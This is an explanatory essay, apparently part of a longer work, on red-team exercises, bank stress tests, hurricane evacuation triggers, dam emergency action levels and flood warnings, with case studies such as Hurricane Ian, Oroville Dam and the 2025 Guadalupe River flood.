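The exercises predate the law, and in the 1990s they exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. The commission cancelled the programme in 1998, then restored it within months after public criticism. Now only Congress can abolish the three-year cycle. The commission may suspend a particular evaluation if holding it would endanger a plant during a heightened threat, and it still has considerable control over the content of the exercises. It postponed full exercises during the pandemic in 2020. An executive order of May 2025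 required it to revise its security rules to reduce burdens it considers unnecessary.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs stress tests that imagine a severe recession and calculate how much capital each large bank would lose. The tests have no attacker, but they belong here because a bad result can limit what the bank pays its shareholders.

Until 2020 the Fed could reject a bank's capital plan. In March 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan to raise its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 5 cents a share and buy back billions of dollars of stock. Citigroup had enough capital on paper, but the Fed found weaknesses in how it forecast its losses. In the second half of that year, the bank spent about $180 million preparing for the next test, which it passed in 2015.

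Since 2020 most of the effect has been automatic. The test sets a stress capital buffer, which a bank must hold on top of a minimum of 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The buffer is

the larger of 2.5% and (fall in the capital ratio under stress + four quarters of planned dividends).

Suppose the imagined recession cuts a bank's ratio from 12% to 8.5%, a fall of 3.5 points, and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of its assets. Its buffer is then 4%, which on top of the 4.5% minimum means it needs 8.5% in total (the largest banks need more). If its actual ratio slips to 8%, it has used part of the buffer and may pay out at most 60% of its recent earnings. This limit applies without a supervisor having to confront the bank. It tightens in steps as the ratio falls, and at 5% the bank may pay out nothing.

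The Fed can still approve a payout above the limit if it judges this safe, and a bank can ask it to reconsider the buffer. In 2025 the Fed cut Morgan Stanley's buffer from 5.1% to 4.3% after such a request. The rules have also loosened over time. A 2018 law exempted many medium-sized banks from the tests or let the Fed test them less often. From 2019 the Fed phased out its power to reject a bank's plan because of poor risk management, the ground it had used against Citigroup. In 2025 it proposed averaging two years of results and publishing its models and scenarios for comment. In February 2026 it voted to leave existing buffers unchanged until 2027 while it revised the models, so the 2026 test would not change any bank's requirement.

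### Do consequences matter more than skill?

The airport cases are strong evidence that the consequences of ignoring a red team's findings matter more than the team's skill. The FAA's red team and later auditors all found serious weaknesses, so a more skilful team would mostly have confirmed what officials already knew. Citigroup, by contrast, changed its procedures within a year of losing a dividend increase.

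Follow-up can matter more than a red team's skill. If a brilliant team finds 90% of a system's weaknesses and managers fix 10% of those, the exercise removes 9% of the weaknesses. If a mediocre team finds 50% and a rule gets 80% of those fixed, the exercise removes 40%. But if the rule also leads managers to narrow the test until the team finds only 10%, the exercise removes 8%, less than with the brilliant team.

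| Test | How realistic | Effect of a failure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA field offices, before 2001 | Low: bomb in plain view | Possible fines | Screening stayed poor |
| FAA red team, before 2001 | High | No penalties; letters nobody tracked | Screening stayed poor |
| Airport audits disclosed in 2015 | High | Officials had to respond, but not to fix anything by a set date | New leadership and retraining; weaknesses two years later |
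| Nuclear exercises since 2005 | Moderate: fixed threat, advance notice | Owner must correct material defects | Few reported failures |
| Bank stress tests, 2014 | Moderate: one imagined recession | Limits on dividends and buybacks | Citigroup rebuilt its process and passed |

The first row is evidence against the simple form of the claim. The FAA's field tests carried penalties, yet screening remained poor, probably because an airline could pass the tests without being able to find a hidden bomb. The nuclear record is also hard to interpret because plants added guards and barriers under separate orders after September 2001, so the 2005 law can't account for all of the decline in failures. A regulator can also punish a private company more easily than a government department can punish itself.

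Organisations sometimes undermine red-team exercises even when the stakes are high. Before 2001, US nuclear plants knew about mock attacks months ahead, and some brought in more guards than they normally used. In 2004 the industry's lobby group hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, although the same company guarded nearly half of the plants. That year federal investigators reported that Wackenhut guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the attack scenarios before a test in 2003.

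Advance notice doesn't always have a measurable effect. In 1999 the FAA's red team was told to notify local officials before it tested a new explosives detector. Dzakovic says in *The Paul Revere Forum* that detection was perfect on his next two trips and fell back when he stopped giving notice. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General looked at all the team's trips and found slightly more failures after the change. But some agents had ignored the instruction, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if everyone gave notice.

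Preparing for a test can also have lasting benefits. A bank that builds better models to pass a test still has them afterwards, whereas a plant that brings in extra guards for the weekend of a test is better protected only until they leave. The larger danger is that an organisation prepares for the test and neglects risks the test doesn't cover. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It had grown too recently to have faced the Fed's stress test, but the test might not have exposed the problem anyway, because the Fed's main scenarios in those years assumed falling rates.

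Attaching legal consequences to a test tends to narrow it. A regulator cannot fairly fine a company unless the company knows what standard it must meet, but a simulated attacker who keeps to a published standard is easier to prepare for than a real attacker. The Fed's plan to publish its models raises the same difficulty. Publication lets banks point out errors and protects them from arbitrary treatment, but also helps them arrange their holdings to suit the model.

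One answer is to run two tests. In the first, the red team may try anything, and an organization that fails isn't penalized but must fix the problem by a deadline. The methods that succeeded are then added to the second test, which has a known standard and penalties for failure. The FAA already had most of this arrangement. If it had added the red team's cluttered bag to its published criteria, its field offices could have fined airlines that missed the bomb inside.

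## Evacuation triggers for hurricanes

Emergency planners on the American hurricane coast try to work out years before a storm who would have to leave, how long this would take, and what forecast should prompt the evacuation order. That forecast can serve as a trigger, which is an observable condition, set in advance, that starts a specified action or requires a specified person to make a decision. How well the trigger works depends partly on how much freedom the plan leaves to the official who gives the order.

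### Preparing the decision

The main reason to evacuate people is storm surge, the seawater a hurricane pushes onto land. Planners estimate how far it could reach with a computer model called SLOSH (Sea, Lake, and Overland Surges from Hurricanes). They simulate storms of each strength on many tracks and record the highest water level for each place.

The Army Corps of Engineers' *Lower Southeast Florida Hurricane Evacuation Study* (1991) shows, with Palm Beach County as an example, how planners estimate clearance time, the hours needed to move the threatened population out of an evacuation zone. Planners divide the area at risk into evacuation zones, then estimate how many people would leave, how soon, in how many cars, and how many would need a public shelter. For Palm Beach County, they used surveys and studies of past evacuations to describe quick, average and slow responses. A traffic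 analysis combines these estimates with information about the road network to calculate the clearance time.

These numbers can go out of date. Palm Beach had 573,000 residents in 1980 and a projected 900,000 in 1990, so the engineers had to redo a study from 1983. The estimates of behaviour are also unreliable. The National Research Council's *Hurricane Elena, Gulf Coast* (1991) notes that people's answers about a hypothetical hurricane are extremely poor predictors of what they do in a real one. In many storms, 20 to 40% of residents outside the evacuation zones also leave, using the same roads, but planners around Tampa Bay had assumed that only people told to leave would go.

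### The latest safe start

FEMA's *Hurricane Evacuation Studies* (2024), a fact sheet from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, gives the rule for timing:

latest start = arrival of tropical-storm-force winds − clearance time.

Tropical-storm-force winds blow at 39 miles an hour or more. The rule uses their arrival instead of landfall because driving becomes dangerous well before the centre of the storm reaches the coast.

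Suppose forecasters expect these winds at 08:00 on Thursday and the clearance time is 30 hours. The evacuation must start by 02:00 on Wednesday. Few people will leave at that hour, so an official who wants them to leave in daylight has to start the evacuation on Tuesday. If staff also need six hours to open shelters and position police, starting at 08:00 on Tuesday means deciding by 02:00 that day, 54 hours before the winds. This schedule leaves no margin for a storm that speeds up.

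Officials can use HURREVAC, a free web tool open only to government emergency managers, to decide when to order an evacuation. According to FEMA's *HURREVAC* (2024), the tool combines the National Hurricane Center's forecasts and surge models with local clearance times, and presents the results as maps, reports and a timeline for decisions. An older FEMA page, *Evacuation Decision Assistance Tool for Government Officials*, explains that the tool adjusts the forecast arrival of the winds for a direct hit or worst case. Officials in a county slightly off the predicted track can therefore see how long they would have if the storm turned towards them.

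The Palm Beach study also expressed the deadline as a distance. If a storm moves at 10 miles an hour, a 30-hour clearance time corresponds to 300 miles. Officials draw an arc at that distance from the county, and they must start the evacuation by the time the edge of the tropical-storm-force winds crosses it.

### What waiting for a better forecast is worth

The earlier officials decide whether to evacuate, the less they know about where the storm will go. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the Hurricane Center's 2025 forecasts for Atlantic storms with the storms' actual tracks. The table converts the report's averages from nautical miles and adds the older figures that the National Research Council quoted.

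| Forecast made | Average error around 1980 | 2020–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours ahead | About 120 miles | 39 miles | 38 miles |
| 48 hours ahead | More than 250 miles | 68 miles | 61 miles |
| 72 hours ahead | Not given | 103 miles | 98 miles |

A three-day forecast of a hurricane's track is now more accurate, on average, than a one-day forecast was around 1980. Still, a 98-mile error can mean that a county expecting the worst of the surge gets hardly any, or the reverse. When a storm runs parallel to a coast, a small change of direction can move landfall a long way. Wind speed is also hard to predict, and in 2025 the average error at 72 hours was about 18 miles an hour, 45% larger than in the previous five years.

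In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) argued that officials should weigh the value of waiting for a more accurate forecast. She modeled storm movement from historical tracks to study how track uncertainty changes with lead time and what this means for evacuation decisions.

A simplified example shows why waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose an evacuation costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100 if the storm hits, so that the action threshold is 10%. The chance of a hit is now 15%. Ordering the evacuation costs 10, and never ordering it costs 15 on average. But suppose that a new forecast in 12 hours will put the chance at 45% (this happens one time in four) or at 5% (three times in four). An official who waits will order the evacuation only in the first case. The average cost is then

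0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25,

which is 3.75 less than going now.

This assumes that everyone can still get out after the delay. Suppose instead that starting 12 hours later leaves 40% of the people in the zone when the winds arrive, so that the order averts only 60 of the 100. The first case then costs 10 + 0.45 × 40 = 28, the average rises to 10.75, and ordering the evacuation now is slightly better. In this example, waiting is better only if the later start leaves fewer than a third of the people behind. Officials can wait for more information with little added danger until the latest safe start, but after that, each forecast they wait for means more people won't get out.

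In practice, officials have to guess at some of these numbers. Gellman (2024) applies the same threshold rule but finds few estimates of what evacuations cost. A local emergency manager quoted in *HVX History* (2022), a set of slides on evacuation decisions, described the job as making "the best wrong decision that I can make".

### Elena and the borrowed trigger

Hurricane Elena crossed the Gulf of Mexico in 1985. On Thursday 29 August, officials from south-east Louisiana to Pensacola, Florida, told people in the most exposed places to leave. The storm turned east on Friday, so evacuees in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama went home, and holidaymakers arrived for the Labor Day weekend. Elena then stalled off Florida's west coast, grew stronger and turned back. Officials ordered a second evacuation on Sunday, and the storm came ashore near Biloxi, Mississippi, on Monday.

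Most officials used the Hurricane Center's warnings as their trigger, ordering an evacuation if a hurricane warning covered their county and not otherwise. The National Research Council says its description of this pattern is only slightly overstated. A warning meant that forecasters expected landfall within about 24 hours. It didn't account for how long a particular county needed to evacuate, and the ends of the warning area were somewhat arbitrary.

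At 6 p.m. on Friday, the warning area reached only the northern edge of Pinellas County, near Tampa, and landfall was forecast in 36 hours. The county planned to act as a whole, so local officials wanted the forecasters to warn either all of it or none. By 11 p.m. the warning covered the whole county, but forecast landfall was only 18 hours away, and parts of the county needed 20 to 26 hours to evacuate. Officials ordered the evacuation anyway. More than 90% of residents in the dangerous beach areas left, and the storm stalled, which gave them extra time.

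In ten counties along the northern Gulf coast, neither evacuation took longer than the clearance time planners had calculated, and some counties finished much sooner. Mobile, Alabama, needed 11 hours in the first evacuation, against a calculated 15.5. The actual times came from conversations with local officials, who had not measured them systematically, and some of the evacuations were only partial.

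### Katrina and Rita

Two hurricanes in 2005 showed the dangers of ordering an evacuation late and of moving too many people. Before Katrina, Mayor Ray Nagin called for a voluntary evacuation of New Orleans on Saturday 27 August and made it mandatory on Sunday morning, less than a day before landfall. Most residents with cars got out, but tens of thousands of people stayed, many without a car.

According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Using Highways During Evacuation Operations for Events with Advance Notice*, authorities usually make no special arrangements for people who need transport during a voluntary evacuation, and transport plans take effect when the evacuation becomes mandatory. An earlier mandatory order in New Orleans would have left more time to find buses and drivers, but it wouldn't have supplied them.

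Rita approached Texas less than four weeks later. More than two million people left the Houston area, including many who lived beyond the reach of the surge. Some families took several vehicles to avoid losing them, which added to the congestion. People sat in traffic for many hours in the heat. A bus carrying nursing-home residents caught fire near Dallas and 23 people died. Counts of deaths connected with the evacuation vary, with the higher ones around 100. The storm then came ashore near the Louisiana border and largely spared Houston.

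An evacuation can kill people as well as cost money. If an evacuation would kill 100 people but save 2,000 in a direct hit, officials who count only lives should order it when the chance of a hit is above 5%. Keeping people off the roads if they don't need to leave lowers that threshold. Lee County, Florida, had a policy designed to do this.

### Lee County and Hurricane Ian

In 2010 Lee County, on Florida's south-west coast, stopped planning for a storm one category stronger than forecast and adopted a "Just-in-Time" policy of evacuating only the zones that needed it according to the wind and surge forecasts. WGCU's *Did Lee County’s “Just-in-Time” evacuation protocol for Hurricane Ian cost lives?* (2022) reports that even under this policy, the most vulnerable people on the coast should have left 48 hours before landfall.

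Under the county's plan, a 10% chance of six feet of surge was enough to prompt the evacuation of Zone A, which includes the barrier islands and the shoreline, according to GBH's *Florida officials face questions over the late evacuation order in Lee County* (2022). Fox 4, a local television station, cited another threshold from the plan, a 40% chance of four feet.

On the night of Sunday 25 September 2022, the Hurricane Center forecast a surge of four to seven feet for the whole Lee County coast. The chance of a six-foot surge at parts of Fort Myers Beach was 40% that night, according to New York Times figures in Gizmodo's *Late Evacuation Orders in Lee County*. This was four times the first threshold, and it also met the second because a six-foot surge is more than four feet.

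| Time | Hours before landfall | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 11 p.m. | 64 | Forecast of four to seven feet of surge |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | 48 | The plan's deadline for the most exposed residents |
| Tuesday, 7 a.m. | 32 | Lee County orders Zone A and parts of Zone B to leave |
| Tuesday, 8 p.m. | 19 | Time by which a county alert tells people to be in shelter |
| Wednesday, 3:05 p.m. | 0 | Landfall, with winds of 150 miles an hour |

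On Monday, neighbouring Charlotte County issued a mandatory evacuation order, and the city of Sanibel, on an island in Lee County, declared a voluntary evacuation. At 6:07 that evening, a Lee County commissioner told residents on Facebook to watch for a special announcement about Zone A at 7 a.m. (WINK News' *Some in Lee County say they felt less informed about Ian* (2022)). Lee County seems to have been close to a decision 13 hours before it gave the order.

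It's hard to say whether the order left enough time, because estimates of the clearance time differ. A Lee County leaflet gives 10 to 10.5 hours for Zone A and 13 to 14 for Zone B. The first order came 13 hours before the 8 p.m. shelter deadline, which was just enough for Zone A by those figures. But a 2020 regional study put Zone A's clearance time at 36 hours, for a much larger population than the leaflet's. By that estimate, the order came too late even if people could have kept driving until landfall.

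County manager Roger Desjarlais said officials had considered an evacuation on Monday but thought the storm's path was too uncertain. The county's incident plan also listed a lack of surge data as a reason to wait, according to Fox 4's *The Evacuation Investigation*, although the Hurricane Center had been communicating with the county consistently. The county later said that surge predictions had risen drastically the day before landfall. That may explain why it extended the order to more zones on Tuesday, but not why it delayed the order for Zone A, where the forecast had met the plan's threshold on Sunday.

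The appeal to uncertainty is weaker than it sounds, because whoever chose a threshold of 10% had already accepted that a surge of that height might not occur nine times in ten. Desjarlais also said that the middle of the forecast cone is the best place to be three or four days out, because the storm never follows that path. A storm will rarely follow that line exactly, but the line is the forecasters' best estimate of the track of the storm's centre, so a county on it has more reason to worry than one at the edge of the cone.

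In The Christian Science Monitor's *Evacuation orders, safety, and Florida’s hurricane culture*, John Renne, who directs an urban studies centre at Florida Atlantic University, called the decision reasonable. If Ian had continued north towards Tampa, he said, the extra cars could have clogged the highways. This is a fair argument against evacuating the whole county on Monday, but a weaker one against moving people off the barrier islands.

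By late October, medical examiners had linked 57 deaths in the county to Ian. Nobody can say how many an earlier order would have prevented, since some people would have stayed anyway. On the morning of landfall, the county's shelters held about 4,000 people and had room for 40,000. About 35,000 had used them before Hurricane Irma in 2017, when the county gave the order two days ahead and no one there died. Irma threatened a larger area, so the two storms aren't directly comparable.

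### Do false alarms keep people at home?

In surveys after false alarms, 80 to 90% of evacuees said they would do the same again. Officials often fear that people who evacuate unnecessarily will stay put next time, but the National Research Council considered this worry overrated. Telephone surveys in Panama City and Panama City Beach found no drop in response between the two evacuations for Hurricane Elena, or in a third that November for Hurricane Kate.

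This is good evidence about one bad season in the 1980s, but weaker evidence about a place that evacuates for nothing every few years. People who say they would leave again may not do so. Elena was also a poor example of a false alarm, because it visibly damaged beaches along the coast before landfall.

False alarms may have more influence on officials than on residents. Lee County adopted its policy to avoid what it called "over-evacuation". Three days before Ian arrived, Florida's emergency director told residents to stay where they were for the time being, and reminded them that over two million more people than necessary had evacuated for Irma. A federal meteorologist who advised the county estimated that 20% of the about six million evacuees, or 1.2 million, had left unnecessarily. Even by the higher figure, most of those who left for Irma had reason to go, but officials remembered the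 unnecessary evacuations and this gave them a reason to wait.

### A trigger or only advice

Lee County's plan set a threshold for evacuation, but crossing it did not automatically trigger any action. The plan, as quoted by CNN (2022), said that a 10% chance of six feet of water "would indicate the need" for evacuation. When the forecast passed that level, no order took effect and officials could keep watching the storm. In the bank stress tests described earlier, by contrast, a fall in a bank's capital limits its dividends without a new decision by a supervisor.

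The start-time rule is also advisory. In Florida, clearance times are only "one input" when county managers decide whether to recommend an evacuation order, according to the Florida Division of Emergency Management's *Statewide Regional Evacuation Study Program*. HURREVAC can show that the latest safe time to start evacuating has passed, but officials must still decide whether to order an evacuation. Access to the tool was probably not the main obstacle during Hurricane Ian, when a record of about 5,000 people used it at once, according to the National Hurricane Program's *The State of HURREVAC* (2024).

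A fully automatic order could send a million people onto roads that a neighbouring county was already filling, a danger that Rita may illustrate, or go out just as the storm turned away. Elena's shifting forecasts would have triggered several such orders. One compromise is to make evacuation the default for the most exposed zone. Once the forecast crossed the threshold, the order would go out at the latest time an evacuation could safely start, unless a named official had cancelled it by then and openly recorded the reason. Less disruptive steps, such as opening shelters and moving hospital patients, could begin automatically at a lower probability.

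Another option is to let a second authority order an evacuation if the first does not. During Hurricane Elena, Florida's governor ordered the whole Panhandle to evacuate on the Sunday. Before Hurricane Ian in 2022, the counties issued the orders, and state officials defended Lee County's timing. A governor's power to step in helps only if the governor disagrees with the county early enough. WPTV's *Lee County leaders, state leaders stand behind waiting to order evacuations* notes that even a mandatory order cannot force people to leave.

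The officials who order an evacuation also have to accept the threshold behind it, because a number they neither chose nor understand is easy to set aside when a storm is coming. In 1982 FEMA paid a consultant $100,000 to build Florida a computer system for evacuation decisions. The consultant chose how much risk to life was acceptable, state officials never understood the reasoning, and the system fell out of use.

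Lee County adopted a new emergency plan in December 2024, two years after Ian. The plan's opening page describes it as "general guidelines" that emergency personnel can modify, and states that it creates no duty enforceable in court (Lee County, 2024). Counties have good reasons for such wording, since no planner can foresee every storm and an official who departs from the plan may be right. But the wording leaves residents without a legal claim under the plan if officials again wait after a forecast crosses a threshold.

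## Emergency levels for dam failures and flash floods

Lee County had days to watch Hurricane Ian approach, but water from a failed dam can reach the nearest houses within minutes, and the first person to notice trouble may be a caretaker alone at night. American dam owners therefore prepare an Emergency Action Plan, which lists what could go wrong at the dam and what each person should do. The plan centers on a short scale of emergency levels. The caretaker matches what they see to a level, which determines whom to call and what to say.

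### From an observation to a phone call

FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (2013) recommend four emergency levels. High Flow means the river is flooding but the dam is sound. Non-failure means a problem needs investigation but won't by itself cause the dam to fail. Potential Failure means the dam could fail but there is still time to prevent it, and Imminent Failure means there is no longer time.

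The guidelines include a sample table for engineers to adapt to each dam. These are some of its entries:

| What the observer sees | Non-failure | Potential failure | Imminent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seepage | New wet area | Cloudy water, or a growing flow | Flow above a set number of gallons a minute |
| Sinkhole | – | A new one | One that is growing rapidly |
| Reservoir level | – | Within a set distance of the dam's top | Water running over the top |
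| Earthquake | Felt near the dam | Visible damage | Uncontrolled release of water |

The sample leaves the threshold numbers blank, so the engineers have to settle in advance what people would otherwise argue about during an emergency. If the caretaker finds muddy water coming out at the foot of the dam, the table gives the level as Potential Failure, and the caretaker starts calling. Mud can mean that the flow is eroding the dam from the inside, but the caretaker doesn't need to know that or convince a manager of it. On the night before the Hamas attack, Israeli officers found an innocent explanation for each sign, and each explanation made them less alarmed. A caretaker may also think the seepage is harmless, but that opinion doesn't change the level.

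The owner's staff declare the level. If failure is imminent, the plan may let the operator on site alert the authorities without getting approval first. A chart posted at the dam shows who calls whom, and ideally nobody has to make more than three or four calls. The owner calls the local emergency managers, the state dam regulator and the owners of other dams on the river. The emergency managers then alert the police, residents and the National Weather Service. Planners have to check details such as whether a 911 call from a company's distant control room would reach the right county.

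The plan can also include scripted messages. In the sample script for Potential Failure, the sender asks the authorities to prepare to evacuate and gives the earliest time the dam might fail. In the script for Imminent Failure, the sender tells them to evacuate the area immediately.

Inundation maps show which places would flood if a dam failed and how soon the water would arrive. Engineers map two cases, a failure during an extreme flood and a failure in fair weather. The fair-weather failure floods less ground, but FEMA considers it the greater danger to life because it takes people by surprise. FEMA's guidelines recommend testing the emergency notification calls every year, talking through an imagined emergency every three or four years, and simulating a full response from the command centres every five years.

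The levels define what an observation means, but local authorities decide whether to evacuate, and FEMA warns owners that declaring a public emergency can be very difficult. At Imminent Failure, the authorities have little to discuss because they may assume that the dam has already failed. At Potential Failure, the dam will probably hold, so a sheriff still has to weigh the disruption of an evacuation against the risk of failure.

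### How many lives an hour can save

In 1988 Curtis Brown and Wayne Graham used data from 24 dam failures and flash floods to estimate how deaths depend on warning time. *A Procedure for Estimating Loss of Life Caused by Dam Failure* (Graham, 1999) gives the formulas as adopted by the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal dam owner. In them, N is the number of people in the flood's path before anyone warns them.

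| Warning time | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Less than 15 minutes | 0.5 × N |
| 15 to 90 minutes | N to the power 0.6 |
| More than 90 minutes | 0.0002 × N |

For a town of 5,000 people, the formulas predict 2,500 deaths with five minutes' warning, about 166 with half an hour, and one with two hours.

Graham later advised against using these formulas. The data included few catastrophic floods, and he suspected that the floods with long warnings had often been mild ones that would have killed few people anyway. If so, the formulas overstate how many lives warnings save. He replaced them with death rates that also depend on how destructive the flood is.

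| Flood | No warning | 15 to 60 minutes | More than 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity: buildings stay on their foundations | 1% | 0.2–0.7% | 0.02–0.03% |
| Medium: homes destroyed, but trees and wreckage offer refuge | 15% | 2–4% | 1–3% |
| High: the flood sweeps the area clean | 75% | 75% of those who stay | 75% of those who stay |

Where the table gives two figures, the lower one applies if the people giving the warning know how bad the flood is. A warning of a few minutes falls between the first two columns, so it is safest to count it as no warning.

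For the same 5,000 people and a medium flood, about 750 would die with almost no warning under the new rates, and 50 with a precise warning of two hours. The warning would save 700 lives, compared with 2,499 under the old formulas. If the evacuation would kill one person on the roads, and officials count only lives, the action threshold is a 1 in 700 chance that the dam fails. A sheriff who waits until failure is more likely than not is waiting for a probability about 350 times as high.

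These rates are rough. Graham adjusted them by judgement to make a consistent pattern, and several are based on a single flood. The Bureau of Reclamation's *RCEM* (2015) replaced the table with graphs that use the depth and speed of the water. The Bureau also advises analysts to report deaths as a range.

The death toll from a dam failure can depend heavily on whether people are warned. Teton Dam in Idaho failed around noon on 5 June 1976, an hour and a quarter after warnings began, and 11 of the 25,000 people at risk died. Laurel Run Dam in Pennsylvania failed without any warning at 2:35 one morning in July 1977, and 40 of the 150 people at risk died. The floods weren't equally violent, so warning doesn't explain all of the difference in death rates, but Graham thinks a 3 a.m. failure at Teton would probably have killed hundreds.

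People also have to believe a warning. At Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, people began warning residents only after a coal-waste dam failed in 1972, and few reacted because there had been at least four earlier false alarms. The flood killed 125 people. This is better evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings than planners found after Hurricane Elena, but it is one case, and the warnings came too late for some people to escape anyway.

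### Oroville and Edenville

The main spillway of Oroville Dam in California, the tallest dam in the United States, broke up on 7 February 2017. To limit flooding at the powerhouse, managers restricted the flow down the damaged spillway, and the lake rose towards an emergency spillway that had never been used. According to the Independent Forensic Team (2018), the managers did this against the advice of engineers and geologists, who had recognised that the rock below the emergency spillway was poor.

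Water went over the emergency spillway on 11 February, as FERC's *Incident Description* records. The next day, erosion moved rapidly uphill towards the concrete weir at the top. That afternoon the sheriff ordered an evacuation, because officials feared the weir might give way within the hour. About 188,000 people had to leave, according to Water News Network's *Final Verdict on Oroville Dam*. Operators released more water down the broken main spillway, which lowered the lake, and the weir held. Most people could go home two days later.

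The feared flood never came, but the Independent Forensic Team called the order a necessary precaution. Its timing was weaker, because the emergency had already lasted five days when residents learned that they might have only an hour. A Potential Failure message on 11 February, when water first went over the emergency spillway, would have given them a day to pack, find transport and move hospital patients.

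At Edenville Dam in Michigan, evacuation began before the dam failed. After heavy rain, the lake passed its previous record level at about 1 a.m. on 19 May 2020, still four feet below the top of the dam. Officials began telling people near the lake to leave that night. The dam failed at about 5:35 p.m., and the water broke through Sanford Dam downstream at about 8:20 p.m. Flesher (2022) reported that the failures forced 10,000 people to evacuate and destroyed 150 homes, but nobody died or was injured, according to ASCE (2021).

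Edenville Dam failed when loose, wet sand inside it suddenly lost its strength, a process called static liquefaction. Part of the downstream side collapsed in less than ten seconds. The more obvious fear had been that water would run over the top and wash the dam away. France, Alvi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams*, found that nobody had seen water seeping out of the ground beforehand, so a caretaker looking for muddy seepage would have had nothing to report. A dip in the top of the dam appeared only about 35 minutes before the collapse.

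The lake level was the only useful early sign, and whether it worked as a trigger depended on the threshold in the plan. The water was still 1 to 1.5 feet below the top when the dam collapsed. If the plan set Potential Failure at four feet below the top, the lake would have reached that level more than 16 hours before the collapse, but it would never have reached a threshold of one foot. The four-foot threshold would have saved lives even though the planners were worried about a different kind of failure.

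### Brumadinho and the missing observation

Static liquefaction also destroyed a dam holding mine waste near Brumadinho, Brazil, at 12:28 p.m. on 25 January 2019. The mining company Vale had its canteen and offices just below, and the mud reached them within a minute or two, at lunchtime. It killed 270 people. The sirens never sounded, and Vale said that the mud had overwhelmed them too quickly.

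Vale had instruments all over the dam, but an expert panel appointed by its lawyers found that none of them had detected significant movement before the collapse. The evidence of danger was a 2018 calculation by the German inspection firm TÜV SÜD, which estimated the dam's safety factor against liquefaction, the ratio of its strength to the load on it, at 1.09. A dam slides at 1, and experts had recommended at least 1.3, but TÜV SÜD still certified the dam as stable.

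An emergency scale based on cracks, seepage and sinkholes has no row for a low safety factor. In FEMA's sample scale, even an abnormal instrument reading counts only as Non-failure until someone investigates. That makes sense for most readings because sensors often go wrong, but it doesn't help with a dam that can collapse in seconds without visible signs. Such a dam needs a trigger that works months before a collapse, for example a rule that people must leave the area below if no engineer will certify the dam.

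Something similar happened two weeks later, on 8 February 2019, when a consultant refused to certify another Vale dam, near the town of Barão de Cocais. The company raised the emergency level, and about 500 people left their homes. The dam didn't collapse, but many of them still couldn't return years later. This kind of trigger can prevent another Brumadinho, but a false alarm can keep people out of their homes for years, at a far higher cost than moving a canteen uphill.

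### The Guadalupe River in July 2025

In Texas the warnings arrived in time, but no local rule turned them into action. The National Weather Service issued a flood watch for the hills around Kerr County on the afternoon of 3 July 2025. At 1:14 a.m. on 4 July it issued a flash flood warning, which sent alerts to mobile phones, and at 4:03 it declared a flash flood emergency, its most urgent category. The Guadalupe rose more than 20 feet within a few hours. The floods killed more than 130 people in central Texas, most of them in Kerr County. The dead included 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the river.

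Nearly three hours passed between the first warning and the emergency declaration. On Graham's scale, a warning of more than an hour is adequate, but many people were asleep, phone coverage along the river was patchy, and the girls at the camp had no phones. The county had no sirens on the river. Several years earlier, it had sought a grant of about $1 million for a flood warning system but did not get it.

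The county could also send its own phone alerts. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked the dispatcher to send one to people in Hunt, a riverside community. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received the message about an hour later, and others not until mid-morning.

At a state legislative hearing in Kerrville at the end of July, the county's emergency coordinator testified that he had been ill and asleep until about 5:30, and the county judge, who heads the county government, had been out of town. Neither absence was unusual on a holiday weekend. FEMA asks dam owners to plan for nights, weekends and holidays, and to name substitutes on the notification chart. A similar plan for the river could have authorised the dispatcher to send the alert as soon as the Weather Service issued a warning.

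The town of Comfort, downstream in the next county, did have sirens. Its fire department sounded them, and nobody there died. Comfort also had news from upstream and several more hours before the water came, so the absence of deaths can't be credited to the sirens alone.

That September, Texas passed two laws that bar the state from licensing youth camps with cabins in a floodplain, with some exceptions, and require detailed emergency plans. Campers in any floodplain cabin must evacuate when the Weather Service issues a flood or flash flood warning for the area. A third law requires sirens in flood-prone parts of the counties hit by the disaster, with state money to help pay for them.

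Under the evacuation rule, a camp evacuates when a forecaster issues a warning, so the camp director no longer has to judge how high the river will rise. The rule will produce false alarms, because a flash flood warning covers a large area and most camps in it will stay dry. But evacuating means only a walk uphill in the rain, perhaps several times a summer, and even a small chance of a flood justifies that.

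### Leaving the person out

Some hazards leave people no time to decide. An earthquake sends out a weak wave at about 6 kilometres a second and a damaging one at about 3.5. Suppose a sensor is 20 kilometres from the epicentre and a railway is 100 kilometres from it. The weak wave reaches the sensor after about 3 seconds, and a computer might need another 4 to identify it. The damaging wave reaches the railway after about 29 seconds, about 22 seconds after the alert. A controller could spend that long reading the message, but a computer can cut the power and start braking.

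Japan's bullet trains brake automatically when sensors detect an earthquake. In the March 2011 earthquake, coastal sensors triggered the brakes on the north-eastern line before the strongest shaking. None of the trains carrying passengers derailed, though an empty one on a test run did. San Francisco's BART railway uses a similar system to slow its trains automatically.

Whether to remove the human decision depends on what a person's check would add. Let p be the share of alarms that are true, C the cost of acting on a false one, and D the extra loss if a true alarm has to wait for someone to confirm it. If the person always judged correctly, checking would save C on each false alarm and lose D on each true one. Automatic action is better when p × D > (1 − p) × C, or

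p > C/(C + D).

Suppose an unnecessary train stop causes a loss of 1, and waiting when the alarm is true causes an extra loss of 500. Automatic braking is then worthwhile if more than about one alarm in 500 is true. If the action is evacuating a city, with a loss of 100 for an unnecessary evacuation and the same loss from waiting, about one alarm in six would have to be true. The same one in six applies to the train if the hazard moves slowly enough that checking first loses only 5. The case for automatic action is strongest when a false alarm does little harm, the hazard is fast and the sensor is reliable. People also make mistakes and sleep through calls, which further reduces the share of alarms that must be true to justify automatic action.

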